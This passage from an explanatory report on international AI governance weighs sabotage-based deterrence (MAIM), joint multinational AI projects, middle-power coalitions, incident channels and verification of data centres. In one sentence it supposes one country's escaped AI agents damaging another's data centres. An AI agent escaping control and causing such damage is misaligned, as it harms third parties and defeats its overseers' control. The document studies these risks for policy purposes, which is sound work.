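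Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work to deter a bid for dominance. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) argues that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but there is no agreement on what an AI bid for dominance looks like. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state can count data centres from satellites, but a better training method may be invisible from outside, so the state might miss a real bid or attack a harmless project.

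Suppose that 5 out of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that warning signs appear in 90% of those bids and 10% of the ordinary projects. A state that sabotaged every project with warning signs would sabotage 14 on average, and about two-thirds of them would be ordinary.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that deterrence has often worked without a precise line, and that states can clarify the line by talking. They focus on attempts to automate AI research so completely that each system builds a better one with little human help. Such a project would still need people and a great deal of computing power, which spies could look for. This focus narrows the problem considerably, but leading companies are already automating parts of AI research. Anthropic reported that its models led 26% of such work by August 2026. A rival would still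 have to decide how much automation should trigger an attack.

The other major objection is that MAIM could lead to escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state would attack first to stop a rival's research programme. The rival might respond with force, especially if the attacker had bombed its territory.

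The proposal would begin with covert sabotage, which a government can absorb without losing face. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 without causing a war, but Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025, it reduced inspectors' access. Covert sabotage may therefore be too weak to stop a determined bid for dominance, and sabotage strong enough to stop one may start a war or end inspections.

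In Patell and Guest's game, a laggard that would lose little by attacking tolerates less risk of being dominated. Making sabotage easier would therefore make the threat of it more believable, but it would also encourage rivals to attack on weak evidence.

MAIM would also make an incident channel harder to use. Covert sabotage is meant to look like an accident, so a government whose training run failed for no clear reason might not report it, for fear of telling the saboteur that the attack had worked. And if one country's escaped agents damaged the other's data centres, the victim might mistake the damage for the start of a sabotage campaign.

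The fear of sabotage may well discourage an open race for dominance between the United States and China, and critics have not shown that it has no effect. But it is a poor basis for inspections, because each visit would help the inspecting state choose targets. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still secure a state's survival, there is also less reason to attack data centres.

### Could several states share control?

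States could run an AI project together instead of threatening to destroy a rival's. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes two versions. One is a joint organisation that develops advanced models and gives its members access to them. The other is an international project for safety research, with large computing resources and access to leading models.

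A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis goes much further, with a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would stop all such work elsewhere. This would remove the race inside the consortium, but members would still need to know that nobody was racing outside it, and hidden data centres would make that hard to verify. A state would also have to give up its own project before it could be sure the others had done the same, an order of steps that Baruch and Gromyko could not agree on in 1946.

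How members share control matters as much as whether they share it. Under Forethought's plan, six of nine founders could unlock the model, so one founder's objection would not stop the other eight. If the rule instead required both American and Chinese approval, either country could stop the project and neither could use it alone, which would give China real power over the leader's actions.

A veto of this kind can reduce the need to trust the leader's character. But a disagreement could shut the project down for months, and the veto only works if neither side can leave with a copy of the model. Splitting the encryption key protects the stored weights, but the model has to be decrypted while it is running, which gives an advantage to whoever guards the building at that moment. Using two heavily guarded sites, one in each country, would give each state the means to seize a working copy, though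 it might seem fairer.

Rivals could instead jointly refuse to train the largest AI models. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above a set amount of computing and require monitoring of large groups of chips. The two countries would not have to share a laboratory, but they would have to monitor each other's chips and put pressure on countries that stayed out. Washington and Moscow did something similar with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they kept their own weapons while restraining other countries, whereas under an AI treaty the two leading powers would have to limit themselves first.

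### What could middle powers do?

A middle power in AI is a country with valuable companies, researchers or equipment but no leading model developer. In his speech at Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney said Canada was working with other democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". (Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres.)

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that such countries pool their money, talent and computing power to develop their own advanced AI. This would reduce their dependence on American supply, a dependence that Britain's testing institute experienced in September, but it would also add another competitor. The members would have to match companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and agree on where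 to build the data centres and who may use the models.

Other proposals have middle powers put pressure on the leaders. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests a coalition that would monitor AI development, restrict trade with countries that refused to join, and grow until even a superpower found it costly to stay out. The coalition's strongest leverage would be over the chip supply chain, if the Netherlands and Taiwan were willing to withhold ASML's machines and TSMC's chips.

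This leverage is real but difficult to use against Washington. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019 at American urging. ASML builds the light source, an important part of those machines, in California, and Taiwan depends on American weapons. Refusing to supply the United States could therefore hurt either country more than it hurt the United States in the short run. A coalition could share those losses by compensating ASML and promising to help any member Washington punished, but that arrangement would need its own guarantee, and the coalition would have no dominant member to provide one.

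Middle powers are better placed to offer services that both rivals want. They could host the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe, supply inspectors or help define what counts as an incident. The Washington–Moscow hotline cable crossed four other countries, two of them neutral, but the superpowers encrypted their messages with coding tapes, so neither had to trust those countries with them. Singapore or Switzerland could play a similar part in AI. But a small host might struggle to resist threats from the leader, so the equipment would have to protect both sides' secrets even from the host.

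### Which tasks can begin without a guarantee?

Rivals can cooperate on responding to AI incidents without a guarantor, and they have already begun to do so on paper. Each side benefits from the first warning it receives, can decide what to reveal, and loses little if the other breaks off contact. A useful agreement would name an office in each capital that answers day and night, list a few kinds of incident that require notice within hours, and oblige the country responsible to help stop the damage. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar duties in 1971 without either protecting the other. The main obstacles in AI are that governments may learn of incidents late and may not believe each other's explanations, and a dominant power could not easily fix either problem.

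Some shared testing can begin too. The two countries could exchange methods, run the same test separately on a model that anyone can download, and compare the results. Chan suggests starting with technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. In the example at the start of this section, cheating on such an exchange gains the cheater 5 once, and the prospect of one more honest exchange is enough to deter it. Tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and tests of unreleased models, reveal too much to start this way. A laggard would want a promise of restraint before joining these, and probably a neutral place to run them.

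Verification inside data centres seems to need a guarantee or a good substitute for one. In the same example, a map of the laggard's chips could be worth 40 to its rival, and the two sides would have to expect at least 13 more exchanges for honesty to be in their interest. Few governments can count on that many while AI is changing quickly. If one side expects to become dominant within two or three years, the later exchanges are worth almost nothing to it.

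The two states can check some things from outside in the meantime. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites they used to count each other's missile launchers. Satellites can also find large data centres and estimate how much power they use, which would support a rough agreement on the number and size of sites. They can't show what the chips are computing, so a laggard could not use them to check whether the leader had kept a promise about its models.
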